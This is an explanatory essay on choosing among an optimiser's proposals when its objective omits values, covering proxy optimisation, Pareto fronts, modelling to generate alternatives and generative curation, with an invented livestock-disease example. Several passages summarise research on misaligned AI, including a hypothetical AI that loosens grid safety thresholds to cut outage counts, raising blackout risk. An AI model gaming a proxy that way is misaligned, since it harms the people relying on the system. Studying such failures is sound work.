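# Choosing among an optimiser's proposals when its objective leaves something out

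## What does it mean for a machine to propose and a person to choose?

Mathematical optimisation is a family of methods for finding which of many possible plans does best by a stated measure. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, trace its early prominence to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Optimisation programs now help to design school bus routes, police districts, treatment plans and power grids. Often the program proposes a plan and a school administrator, clinician or minister makes the decision.

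The arrangement becomes difficult when the measure leaves something out. A program that searches for the cheapest plan will find cheap plans, regardless of their other qualities, and the person in charge may reject them for a reason that wasn't part of the search.

### The terms, and an example

An optimiser is a program that searches possible plans for those that score best on a stated objective. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, such as profit, journey time or cost. Constraints are rules that a plan must satisfy, and a plan that satisfies all of them is feasible. Laufer and colleagues give the standard form as maximising f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where x is a plan, f(x) is its score, and each g is a rule such as "spending minus budget must not exceed zero". Minimising cost fits the same form because it is equivalent to maximising minus the cost.

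The chooser is the person or body that decides which plan to carry out. The menu is the set of plans the optimiser proposes, and the fallback is what happens if the chooser refuses them all. Rejection can mean refusing the whole menu or only the plan that the objective ranks best.

Suppose a disease breaks out among livestock and a minister must choose how to control it. Governments have faced such choices in real epidemics, but every number in the table is invented. The optimiser's objective includes only cost. The suffering figures come from a separate estimate, which the minister can read but the optimiser does not use.

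| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Severe animal suffering (units) | Cost above the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0% |
| B | 101 | 88 | 1% |
| C | 102 | 85 | 2% |
| D | 108 | 30 | 8% |
| E | 109 | 80 | 9% |
| F | 125 | 15 | 25% |
| Fallback | 120 | 20 | 20% |

The last column helps identify the near-optimal set, which contains all plans whose score lies within a stated distance, the slack, of the best score. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) defines the set as every feasible x with f(x) ≤ τ, where f is now a cost and τ is the highest acceptable cost. With a slack of 2%, τ is £102 million and the set contains A, B and C. It excludes D and E, which are 8% and 9% above the lowest cost.

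Accepting a slightly lower score can greatly change something the objective leaves out. Viens and colleagues show this with a toy problem in two quantities, of which the objective counts only the first. The highest possible score is 100, and the only plan that reaches it has a value of 1 on the uncounted quantity. If a score of 99 is acceptable, the uncounted quantity can rise to 100. In a slightly different version of the problem, plans with every value of the uncounted quantity from 1 to 100 tie for the best score, and the software picks one arbitrarily. The problem is contrived, but it shows that plans with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in other respects.

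With several objectives there is usually no single best plan, because improving one objective means giving up some of another. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all such plans. If the optimiser counted suffering as well as cost, the front would contain five of the six plans: A, B, C, D and F. E would not be on it, because D is cheaper and causes less suffering.

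### Why "optimal" does not justify a plan

Plan A is optimal, meaning that no feasible plan scores better on the stated objective. Knowing this is useful because it shows how much more each alternative would cost. A minister who prefers D, for example, can see that it costs £8 million more than the cheapest way of controlling the disease. Concluding that the minister ought to carry out A also requires assuming that the objective and constraints together cover everything that matters and give it the right weight. Laufer and colleagues worry that people overlook this assumption because optimisation can appear objective and exhaustive.

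Part of their argument compares two optimisation problems that are identical except that one minimises what the other maximises. The two optimal solutions lie at opposite extremes. On the invented figures, maximising cost makes F optimal. They add that anyone can present any decision as the solution to some optimisation problem by narrowing the feasible set far enough. An official who had already settled on E could find grounds to exclude A, B, C and D, run the program on the remaining plans, and truthfully report that E was the cheapest feasible plan.

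The swap is relevant to real models even though nobody sets out to maximise the cost of disease control. Minimising is sensible because there is a case for keeping costs down, and that case has to come from outside the mathematics. Where it is strong and nothing else is at stake, as when a delivery firm chooses between equally safe routes, an optimal plan may well be the right one, so the argument gives no reason to distrust optimisers in general.

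Including the missing value in the model doesn't help much if it takes the wrong form. If the ministry adds a constraint that suffering must not exceed 85 units, the cheapest feasible plan becomes C, which causes exactly 85. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. Their example is a housing developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats and, to maximise profit, includes no more than that. A constraint rules out some plans, but it gives no reason to prefer a permitted plan that causes 30 units of suffering to one that causes 85.

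Designers leave values out of an objective for different reasons. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company whose model picks the cheapest textile supplier, a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was deliberate if the designer knew about the conditions and careless if not. The model looks the same either way, so telling which it was takes evidence about the people who built it.

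### Omitted facts and omitted values

An omitted consideration is anything that matters to the chooser but is not part of the objective. A chooser can disagree with the ranking because of such a consideration, but a chooser who cares only about the objective can also disagree, because she has information that the model lacks. These two reasons are easy to confuse, and much of the evidence about people and algorithms bears on only one of them.

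Suppose the minister learns that a bridge has closed on the haulage route for plan A, and that the detour will raise the plan's cost to £112 million. This is an omitted fact, and once someone enters the new figure, the optimiser will rank A below B, C, D and E without any change to its objective. Suffering, by contrast, is an omitted value. Even if everyone knows and accepts the figure of 90 units, the ranking stays the same because the objective gives suffering no weight. To account for suffering, somebody has to change the objective, add a constraint, or leave the matter to the chooser.

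Some cases are mixed. The minister may learn that slaughter teams are short-staffed, so sick animals will wait longer under plan A. That is a fact, but it counts against A for her only because she cares about suffering, which a model of cost alone does not include.

An observer can't tell why a person refused a proposal from the refusal alone. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research centre at the University of Chicago, met this problem when it studied New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge's decisions don't match the predicted risk that defendants will fail to appear in court, she may be predicting badly, or she may be acting on her own preferences or on information missing from the data.

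Work on machine-made menus often blurs the distinction between missing information and missing values. In *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, Li and Zhu (2024) write the desirability of a plan a as Y(a) + U(a), where Y is the part the analyst can compute and U is everything else. Their examples of U include ethical considerations and personal preferences, but also whether a plan is practical to implement, which is at least partly a question of fact. Combining them may do no harm when the aim is to build a useful menu, but it means that a menu that performs well on U could be making up for missing information, missing values, or both. Experiments tend to focus on missing information, because an experimenter needs a score for judging choices and the program's own objective is the convenient one.

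### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest design offers one recommendation and a veto. Two neighbouring levels fit this description on a scale of automation on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the recommendation within a limited time. The chooser can say no at either level, but an absent or hesitant chooser gets the fallback at level 5 and the recommended plan at level 6.

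With a veto, the minister sees only plan A and can accept or reject it. Rejecting it costs £20 million more and spares 70 units of suffering, so rejection makes sense if she would pay more than about £286,000 to spare one unit. She would prefer plan D to A if she would pay more than about £133,000 per unit. A minister who would pay £200,000 therefore accepts A without being shown D, which she would prefer, so her acceptance is poor evidence that the objective matched her concerns.

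A person choosing among several Pareto-optimal plans has more to do. In the lecture slides *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, Miettinen divides the work between an analyst, who is responsible for the mathematics, and a decision maker, who expresses preferences and makes the final choice. In some methods, the decision maker picks from a precomputed sample of the Pareto front. In interactive methods, she looks at one plan, names the objectives she wants improved and those she will allow to get worse, and receives new plans. She can learn during this process that her hopes were unrealistic, and change her mind.

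The minister can trade off only the objectives used to build the front. If cost is the only objective, the front is plan A alone. Adding the length of the outbreak might put more plans on the front, but she still could not ask for less suffering. Miettinen warns that ignoring plans off the front is acceptable only if no objective has been left unexpressed or approximated. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, an early critique of such models, argues more sharply that, because of omitted elements, the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among plans that the analysis has discarded. Suppose that only E would save a rare breed. A minister who cares enough about the breed should choose E, but a Pareto front built on cost and suffering will never include it, because D beats E on both.

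A menu of near-optimal plans is a response to that problem. The optimiser gives up a stated amount of score and offers plans from the wider set, usually chosen to differ from one another. Methods that search for such plans are usually called modelling to generate alternatives (MGA). *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) gives two reasons for the approach. The difference in score between good plans may be much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem's definition, and people may prefer a plan for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political favour. With 10% slack, the minister could see plans A to E, including the one that saves the breed, although no one had given the optimiser any information about breeds or suffering.

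Viens and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between the two kinds of menu. Pareto methods work if the analyst knows the further concern in advance and can express it in a form the software can handle. Near-optimal alternatives work better if the concern is unknown at the start or takes the form of a ranking by a public utility commission. But Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that exploring the near-optimal set does not by itself ensure that the plans reflect the interests of the people affected, and if they do, it may be by accident.

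The chooser compares plans, and Li and Zhu assume only that she can recognise the best of those in front of her, even if she could not have described it beforehand. This seems realistic. They cite police districts drawn to balance workload, which people rejected over highway access and the integrity of neighbourhoods, concerns that are difficult if not impossible to quantify. The menu of plans has to be short (at most five in one districting project). If she finds none of them acceptable, the chooser in their scheme asks for another batch, so refusal need not lead straight to the fallback.

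In the last design, the person must pick from a restricted list of actions, called a compulsory action set. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built one for a game in which players fight a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, an AI agent scores the burning tiles, and the player chooses one to extinguish. Tiles outside the set appear faded, and the player cannot select them.

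The rule for building the set is similar to near-optimality. The system rescales the agent's scores to run from 0 to 1, adds a small random boost to every action except the best, and keeps the actions that score within ε of the top. At ε = 1, the player can choose any action. At ε = 0, only the agent's highest-scoring action remains, provided the random boost is small enough. For the six disease plans, an ε of 0.1 without the random boost would keep A, B and C, the same three plans as a near-optimal menu with 2% slack.

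The minister's choice depends on whether she can refuse all three plans. Suppose she would pay £500,000 to spare a unit of suffering. On an ordinary menu, which lets her refuse, she rejects all three and takes the fallback, with 20 units of suffering. If she has to pick one of the three, her best choice is C, with 85 units.

The case for compulsion rests on people making worse choices when they have more freedom, so it depends on how we measure "worse". Straitouri and colleagues' mathematical framework allows for a person who has facts the system lacks, such as a doctor who has talked with the patient. But they judged both the players and the agent by the game's own reward, which counts only how many tiles catch fire. A player who let a few more tiles burn elsewhere to save one particular corner of the forest would have scored lower.

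## Why can every option on an optimal menu be bad in the same way?

Reducing animals' suffering usually costs money, for vaccines or extra vets, and an optimiser that minimises cost and ignores suffering will cut any spending that does not pay for itself. In the livestock example, the three cheapest plans, A, B and C, cause between 85 and 90 units of suffering, while D causes only 30 but costs too much for a menu with 2% slack.

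### One budget and two goods

Suppose a ministry has £100 million to divide between tracing infected farms and caring for sick animals. It spends £x million on tracing and £y million on care, where neither x nor y can be negative and x + y cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only tracing, so the optimiser maximises x.

If a plan spends anything on care (y > 0), moving £1 from care to tracing keeps the ministry within its budget and raises x, so the plan is not optimal. The only optimal plan is therefore x = 100 and y = 0. Care gets no funding because the same money raises the score when spent on tracing, not because the objective penalises care.

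Accepting a slightly lower score barely helps. With 2% slack, x must be at least 98, so no plan on the menu can spend more than £2 million on care. The plans might differ in which farms the inspectors visit first or how many laboratories they use, but they all neglect the animals. With 10% slack, the limit on care rises to only £10 million.

The slack leaves more room when each point of score given up adds more of the omitted good. If one point adds r units, slack of s can raise that good above its minimum by at most r × s × the best score. Here r is 1. In the toy problem from Viens and colleagues it is 99, which is why a 1% loss of score could transform the omitted good. In the livestock table the rate varies. Spending £2 million more than the cheapest plan spares 5 units of suffering, and spending £8 million more spares 60, but a menu with 2% slack narrowly excludes the plan that spares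 60.

Whether the neglect does harm depends on what the ministry values. Suppose the value of a plan is √x + √y, so that each extra pound spent on either good adds less value than the one before. If the ministry starts with £10 million on tracing and £90 million on care, the value is 12.6. Moving £40 million to tracing raises it to 14.1, the highest possible. Moving another £40 million brings it back to 12.6, and moving the last £10 million reduces it to 10. An official who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was working.

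### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends the argument to any number of goods. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the level of each attribute and C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

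The person cannot change the world directly, so she gives a machine a proxy objective to pursue. The proxy covers fewer than L attributes and increases when any of them increases. The machine then changes the world gradually, approaching the highest proxy score the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The proof uses the same swap as the budget example. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The theorem does not strictly apply to the livestock table, because the minister has only six plans and cannot make such small trades, but the cheapest plan still causes the most suffering.

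Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not even be a bad one. A second theorem identifies when it must be bad. Choose any level of utility u, however low, where utility measures how much the person values a state. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually leave her at or below u if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
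- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the proxy.

Diminishing returns help to explain the compactness condition. If a pound spent on tracing were always worth as much as a pound spent on care, the ministry would lose nothing by moving the whole budget to tracing. The harm arises because the last pounds taken from care would have done more good there than they do in tracing. The theorem also includes the converse. If the compactness condition fails, a machine can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without permanently driving utility down.

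Their illustration is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The designers' proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the sum of those two gives them about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so the total is about 14.1. In the simulation, as in the ministry's budget, utility rises at first and then falls, and it ends below its starting level for every choice of two attributes. These results come from a formula, so they show that the mechanism is coherent but don't measure how strongly it operates on any real platform.

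### The remedies they propose

One remedy is to have the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain for the person too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are numerous and perhaps unknown. The remedy can also rule out trades the person would welcome. If the minister required suffering to be no higher than the fallback's 20 units, only F would qualify, and it costs £5 million more than the fallback. D would save £12 million compared with the fallback and cause 10 more units of suffering, which many ministers might accept.

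The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This guarantees nothing if the machine can be wasteful, because the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers omitted attributes only to the extent that this frees resources for the proxy. The person then includes in the proxy the attributes that currently give her the most extra utility per unit of resources. Under these assumptions, any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also makes her better off.

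In the budget example, she would begin by counting tracing, because an extra pound spent there does about three times as much good as one spent on care. She would stop when the split reached £50 million each, because the two would then be equally worthwhile. The method depends on her checking often enough to notice when that happens.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the machine trades only between the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources and keeps the rest fixed. If the person's utility and the resource constraint have suitably smooth and regular shapes, this process leads to her best possible state. But this is demanding, because she has to know how much she values each attribute at every step. An official who hasn't noticed that suffering is missing from the objective has no reason to revise it.

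### When the omitted good survives

The swap argument applies only when lowering the omitted good releases something the counted good can use. If the cheapest way to end an outbreak is to vaccinate early, so that fewer animals fall ill, minimising cost will also reduce suffering. If the two goods use entirely separate resources, optimising the counted good doesn't push the omitted one in either direction, and the omitted good's level may depend on how the software breaks ties.

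An ordinary correlation does not provide this kind of protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of possible routes to catastrophe, points out that even when a measure correlates positively with its target, maximising the measure may not maximise the target. A minister who compared only D and E would see that the cheaper plan causes less suffering, and might conclude that saving money spares animals. But if she kept cutting costs, she would move from D, with 30 units of suffering, to A, with 90. To rely on the correlation, she would need to know that it holds among the cheapest plans, because those are the ones the search finds.

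A guaranteed minimum can also prevent serious harm if it is high enough. If the law required at least £40 million for care, the optimiser would spend exactly £40 million on care and £60 million on tracing. The value would be 14.07, almost equal to the best possible 14.14. By the first theorem, the omitted good still falls to its minimum, but that minimum is now acceptable. A weak guarantee, like the earlier cap of 85 units of suffering, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

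It matters which value is the objective and which is the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare private transport firms that maximise profit while meeting contractual standards of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can serve poor neighbourhoods very differently. Similarly, if the livestock ministry minimised suffering with costs capped at £110 million, the optimiser would propose D. With a cap of £125 million, it would propose F, which costs £17 million more and spares 15 more units of suffering, because the objective would now leave out any costs below the cap.

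Finally, the search might stop early. In the budget example, pursuing tracing helped until the split was equal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more abstract model, in which a highly capable AI system pursues a fixed objective that only partly captures its designer's preferences. Under the paper's conditions, full optimisation does worse than a policy chosen in ignorance, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. But at some limited degree of optimisation, a suitable objective containing very little information does better than that policy.

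In the paper's hypothetical example, a system manages software for an electricity grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The paper's main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although the paper also covers a case with groups of equally valuable outcomes. In practice, however, a ministry can usually expect similar plans to cause similar suffering. The theorem about limited optimisation shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it.

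### What the minister's answer reveals

Suppose the minister judges plans by total loss, which is cost + w × suffering. The weight w is the amount, in millions of pounds, that she would pay to prevent one unit of suffering. The optimiser still minimises cost alone. It offers her A, B and C, and she can refuse all three.

| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Suffering (units) | Total loss at w = 0.2 | Total loss at w = 0.5 |
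|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 118 | 145 |
| B | 101 | 88 | 118.6 | 145 |
| C | 102 | 85 | 119 | 144.5 |
| D | 108 | 30 | 114 | 123 |
| E | 109 | 80 | 125 | 149 |
| F | 125 | 15 | 128 | 132.5 |
| Fallback | 120 | 20 | 124 | 130 |

At w = 0.2, she picks A (total loss 118) over the fallback (124). As in the earlier veto example, she would have preferred D (114) if she had seen it.

At w = 0.5, she refuses the menu because even C, at 144.5, is worse than the fallback, at 130. D, which is not on the menu, is better than the fallback, at 123, so the ministry's analysts would be wrong to conclude that no plan could have satisfied her.

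Other weights give similar results. The thresholds from the veto example still apply, so any minister with w between about 0.13 and 0.29 accepts A but would prefer D. Any minister with a higher w refuses the menu. If she could see all six plans, she would never choose the fallback, because she would always prefer one of the plans left off the menu: D if w is below 1.2, and F if w is above 1.

So we can't infer from the minister accepting a plan that the objective omitted nothing, or from her rejecting them all that no acceptable plan existed. If D were impossible, a minister with w = 0.5 would refuse the same menu and take the same fallback, and this time she would be right that nothing better was available. Someone has to search for plans like D to tell the two cases apart. Such a menu can arise without anyone trying to steer her, though a proposer with an interest in the result could build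 one on purpose.

### Why a Pareto front may not include the right plan

Adding a second objective gives the minister more to choose from, but it may not bring in D. Suppose the ministry also wants a short outbreak, and plan A takes 10 weeks, B 9, C 8, D 11, E 12 and F 14. The Pareto front for cost and duration consists of A, B and C. The minister must now decide how much to pay for a shorter outbreak, and the front describes that trade-off correctly. It leaves out D because A is both cheaper and faster.

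No plan on the front wastes money or time, but the front is computed without regard to suffering, and the three plans cause 85 to 90 units of it, as before. A minister with w = 0.5 would still prefer D to all of them unless she valued each week saved at more than about £7 million. Sampling the front more finely would not help her, because D is not on it. If the analysts add suffering as a third objective, D joins the front, since no other plan does at least as well on all three.

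*The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) gives some idea of the loss. It takes a standard test problem with six objectives, computes a Pareto front for every pair, and compares the plans on those fronts with a compromise that balances all six. The best plans on the two-objective fronts beat the compromise on the chosen pair, but on average they lose more on the other four objectives than they gain on the pair. One artificial problem can't establish how large the loss would be elsewhere, but the loss is in the direction the budget example suggests.

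Even with every objective included, someone still has to choose among the plans on the front. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) notes that, for economists, choosing a point on the front is precisely the question of fairness. A, D and F would all be on the minister's front for cost and suffering, and she would need some view about w to choose between them.

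An optimiser can make this choice badly even if its objective counts everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study only proxies that omit an attribute. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this is too narrow, because a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the person's real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up that criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, every point on the Pareto front is the best one according to some objective that increases with every attribute, so if the front contains a terrible point, some such objective leads to it. In their example, a system running a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it values meals so much more that it sacrifices satisfaction completely.

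Their result shows that such objectives exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one. It also matters whether the optimiser makes the final decision or only draws up a menu. Suppose the livestock ministry includes suffering in its objective but gives it a weight of only 0.1, far too low for a minister who would pay £500,000 per unit. The optimiser still ranks A first, with a score of 109, but D now scores 111. That is within 2% of the best, so D appears on the menu and the minister can choose it.

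## How can a menu be built to allow for what the model leaves out?

In the last example, Plan D reached the minister's menu because the ministry had counted suffering, though with too little weight. Analysts often know less than that. They may suspect that the objective leaves something out without knowing what, and they still have to offer a set of plans. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), the search for near-optimal plans that differ from one another, grew out of this problem.

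### Searching for plans that differ

In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), the engineer E. Downey Brill proposed using models to produce plans that people could compare and develop further, and criticised the hope of getting "the answer" from a model.

Producing more plans was not enough, because the plans tended to be alike. *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) describes an earlier search for regional wastewater systems that returned too many plans, most of them nearly the same. Another method for choosing sites looked for plans that shared few sites with the optimum, but those plans could still closely resemble each other. Many plans along a Pareto front were also very similar.

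Brill's method, Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ), steers each new plan away from all the earlier ones. It works on the decision variables, which are the quantities that make up a plan, such as the capacity of each treatment plant:

1. Find the optimal plan and note its score.
2. Choose the slack, which sets the worst acceptable score.
3. List the decision variables that are above zero in the optimal plan.
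4. Set the original objective aside. Among plans with an acceptable score, find the one that makes the least use of the listed variables.
5. Add any variables that the new plan brings into use, and repeat step 4. Stop when no new variables appear or when there are enough plans.

Step 4 minimises the sum of x_k over all k in K, the list of variables already in use, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f\*, where f\* is the lowest possible cost and ε is the slack. Later MGA methods mostly keep the constraint and change the sum. In *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, Van de Laar (2025) writes a range of these methods in one form that gives each variable a weight. The methods differ in how they set the weights. HSJ gives every variable in use the same weight and the others zero. Some methods draw the weights at random, and others maximise or minimise one variable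 at a time within the slack.

Chang and colleagues tried HSJ on a wastewater problem, with slacks of 5% and 10%. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied it to a regional planning commission's land-use model and found plans that met the targets for every modelled objective but had drastically different patterns of land use. Neither result establishes that the plans differed in ways that would matter to anyone. An earlier trial on a hypothetical land-use problem is more relevant, because Chang and colleagues report that its HSJ plans also differed on an issue the model had left out.

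Brill, Flach and colleagues, who designed MGA, also tested the idea on people. *MGA* (1990) reports experimental evidence that a person and a program together perform better when the person sees a few different plans than when she sees a set of similar ones. Similar plans might come from a sensitivity analysis, which reruns a model with slightly altered inputs. A designer still has to decide how the plans should differ.

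### How a different plan can be just as bad

In the livestock example, a slack of 10% admits plans A to E. To run HSJ, we need to know what each plan does, so suppose that under each one the ministry divides 100,000 animals among slaughter, confinement in crowded sheds until the outbreak passes, and vaccination. The figures are again invented.

| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Slaughtered (thousands) | Confined (thousands) | Vaccinated (thousands) | Suffering (units) |
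|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 101 | 85 | 0 | 15 | 88 |
| C | 102 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 85 |
| D | 108 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| E | 109 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Plan A uses slaughter and vaccination, so HSJ looks for the plan that puts the fewest animals through those two methods. Plans B, C and D put all 100,000 through them, while E puts only 10,000, so E joins the menu. Plans A and E together use all three methods, and every plan totals 100,000 animals across the three, so the search stops.

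The minister therefore sees only A and E. If she would pay £500,000 to prevent a unit of suffering, she refuses both and takes the fallback, although she would have preferred D, which was within the slack. HSJ did not generate D because D uses the same methods as A in different proportions.

A different choice of weights would have found plan D. If the ministry had searched for the plan that vaccinates the most animals while costing no more than 10% above the minimum, D would have come first. A method that maximises and minimises each variable in turn would routinely include that search, and with three variables it takes only six searches. But with thousands of variables the analysts have to group them or choose among them, and with a poor grouping they can miss a plan like D again.

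The reverse mistake is also possible, because two plans that look almost identical may differ greatly in what people care about. A plan that stuns animals before slaughter may differ from one that doesn't in a single variable out of hundreds, so a search for distant plans would treat them as near-copies.

### How much is variety worth?

HSJ treats every plan within the slack as equally acceptable, so it has no way to weigh a loss of score against a gain in variety. Li and Zhu propose a way to do so, which they call generative curation. As before, the desirability of a plan is Y + U, where Y is the part the analyst can compute and U is everything else. The chooser will carry out only one plan, so a menu is worth as much to her as its best member. Li and Zhu therefore look for the menu of m plans that maximises the expected value of

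max {Y(a₁) + U(a₁), …, Y(a_m) + U(a_m)}.

U is unknown, so they model it as a Gaussian process, which means that its values for any list of plans follow a joint normal distribution. They also assume that its mean is zero, its standard deviation σ is the same for every plan, and the correlation between its values for two plans depends only on how far apart the plans are. In other words, the analyst can't predict whether the chooser will like a plan's unmodelled features, but expects her to feel much the same about similar plans.

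A case with two plans shows what follows from this. Suppose the menu already contains the plan with the best score, and the analyst can add one more, which scores d points worse. Let ρ be the correlation between the two values of U. The expected gain from adding the second plan is

θ φ(d/θ) − d Φ(−d/θ), where θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and θ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values of U.

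With σ = 10, a near-copy with the same score (d = 0) and a correlation of 0.9 has θ = 4.47, and adding it gives an expected gain of 1.78 points. An unrelated plan that scores 3 points worse (d = 3, ρ = 0) has θ = 14.14, and adding it gives an expected gain of 4.27. The chooser would prefer the near-copy to the original half the time, but it would then be better by only about 3.6 points on average. She would prefer the unrelated plan about 42% of the time, and it would then be better by about 10.3 points on average. The unrelated plan remains the better addition until its score is about 11 points below the best.

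The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1, the near-copy adds 0.18 points and the unrelated plan adds only 0.01, because the unmodelled features are too small to make up for a loss of 3 points. Li and Zhu say σ is typically unknown and analysts must calibrate it to the people concerned. This means estimating how much the objective leaves out, and an official who hasn't noticed the omission is likely to set σ too low.

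For longer menus, Li and Zhu maximise a conservative estimate of the menu's value:

average score + σ√(1 − ρ) E_m.

Now ρ is the average correlation between plans on the menu, and E_m is the expected highest value among m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. E_m is 0 for one plan, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The second term is larger when the plans are more diverse. It is zero when m is 1, so an analyst who can offer only one plan should offer the one with the best score, provided that U averages zero.

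This way of rewarding diversity differs from maximising the distance between plans. Li and Zhu prove that if plans lie along a line and a program maximises the average squared distance between them, the program puts half of them at each end of the near-optimal range and none in between. They also calculated the best distribution for a very large σ, assuming that correlation fades smoothly with distance, and found a cluster in the middle as well as at each end.

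### Two ways to build the menu, and how they did

One of Li and Zhu's programs trains a neural network to turn random numbers into plans. At each step, the program generates batches of plans, calculates their average score plus the diversity term, and adjusts the network to raise the total. The trained network can produce a new batch whenever the chooser asks for one.

Their other program suits problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, such as which district an area belongs to. In each round, it adds a little random noise to the calculation, then finds a plan with a high score and a low average similarity to the last 50 plans it kept. The new plan replaces the oldest of the 50. After 1,000 rounds, the most recent plans form the menu.

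Li and Zhu compared these programs with simpler methods on three artificial problems. Two involve choosing a point on a line or a plane, and the third is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing among ten items without exceeding a weight limit. They drew U at random, gave each method a menu of 20 plans, and repeated the test 50 times. The table gives the average regret, which is how far the best plan on the menu fell short of the most desirable plan possible. Regret can be compared only within a column.

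| Method | Line | Plane | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative curation, neural network | 0.005 | 0.573 | not used |
| Generative curation, repeated search | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 |
| Greatest distance between good plans | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 |
| Best score only | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 |
| Random plans | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 |

Searching for the best score 20 times did badly because it kept finding almost the same plan. Maximising distance, the approach closest to traditional MGA, helped but left much more regret than generative curation did. But the tests favoured generative curation, because U came from the kind of random process the method assumes.

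Li and Zhu also used data from Atlanta, where the police department had rejected an optimal plan partly over highway access. They grouped 78 police areas into six zones with workloads as equal as possible. Using emergency calls from 2013 to 2017, they generated menus of five plans and again simulated U, since they had no record of what the police wanted. They tried assumed values of σ from 0 to 100,000, and their method had lower regret than the others when the value was between 10 and 1,000. In separate runs, the five plans were identical when σ was 1. At 10, the plans differed considerably and the workloads were only slightly less equal, but at 50 the workloads were noticeably less equal.

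One of the plans they generated closely resembles the one the department adopted in 2019. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they noticed the resemblance afterwards, in one of several plans. The search had also allowed fewer than ten areas to change zone, so any modest revision of the old map would have had much in common with the new one.

The Atlanta case also shows how much depends on the measure of similarity. Li and Zhu's measure counts differences in how two plans assign areas to zones, so a plan that moves a single area counts as a near-copy, even if that area contains the highway junction the police care about.

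### What the formula assumes about the missing value

For the livestock plans, let £1 million count as one point and σ be 10, and suppose that B has a correlation of 0.9 with A, while D and E are unrelated to A. Adding B to a menu that contains only A gives an expected gain of 1.33, adding D gives 2.52, and adding E gives 2.25. The formula correctly gives D a higher value than B, which is nearly a copy of A, but it rates E almost as highly as D because it takes into account only that both plans differ from A and that E costs £1 million more than D.

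The assumption that U averages zero is a more serious problem. It implies that the cheapest plan is no more likely than any other to be bad on what the model ignores. The budget example suggests the opposite, because an optimiser takes resources from an omitted good whenever doing so would improve the score. If suffering rises as cost falls, U will tend to be lowest near the optimum, which is where a search with a small slack looks.

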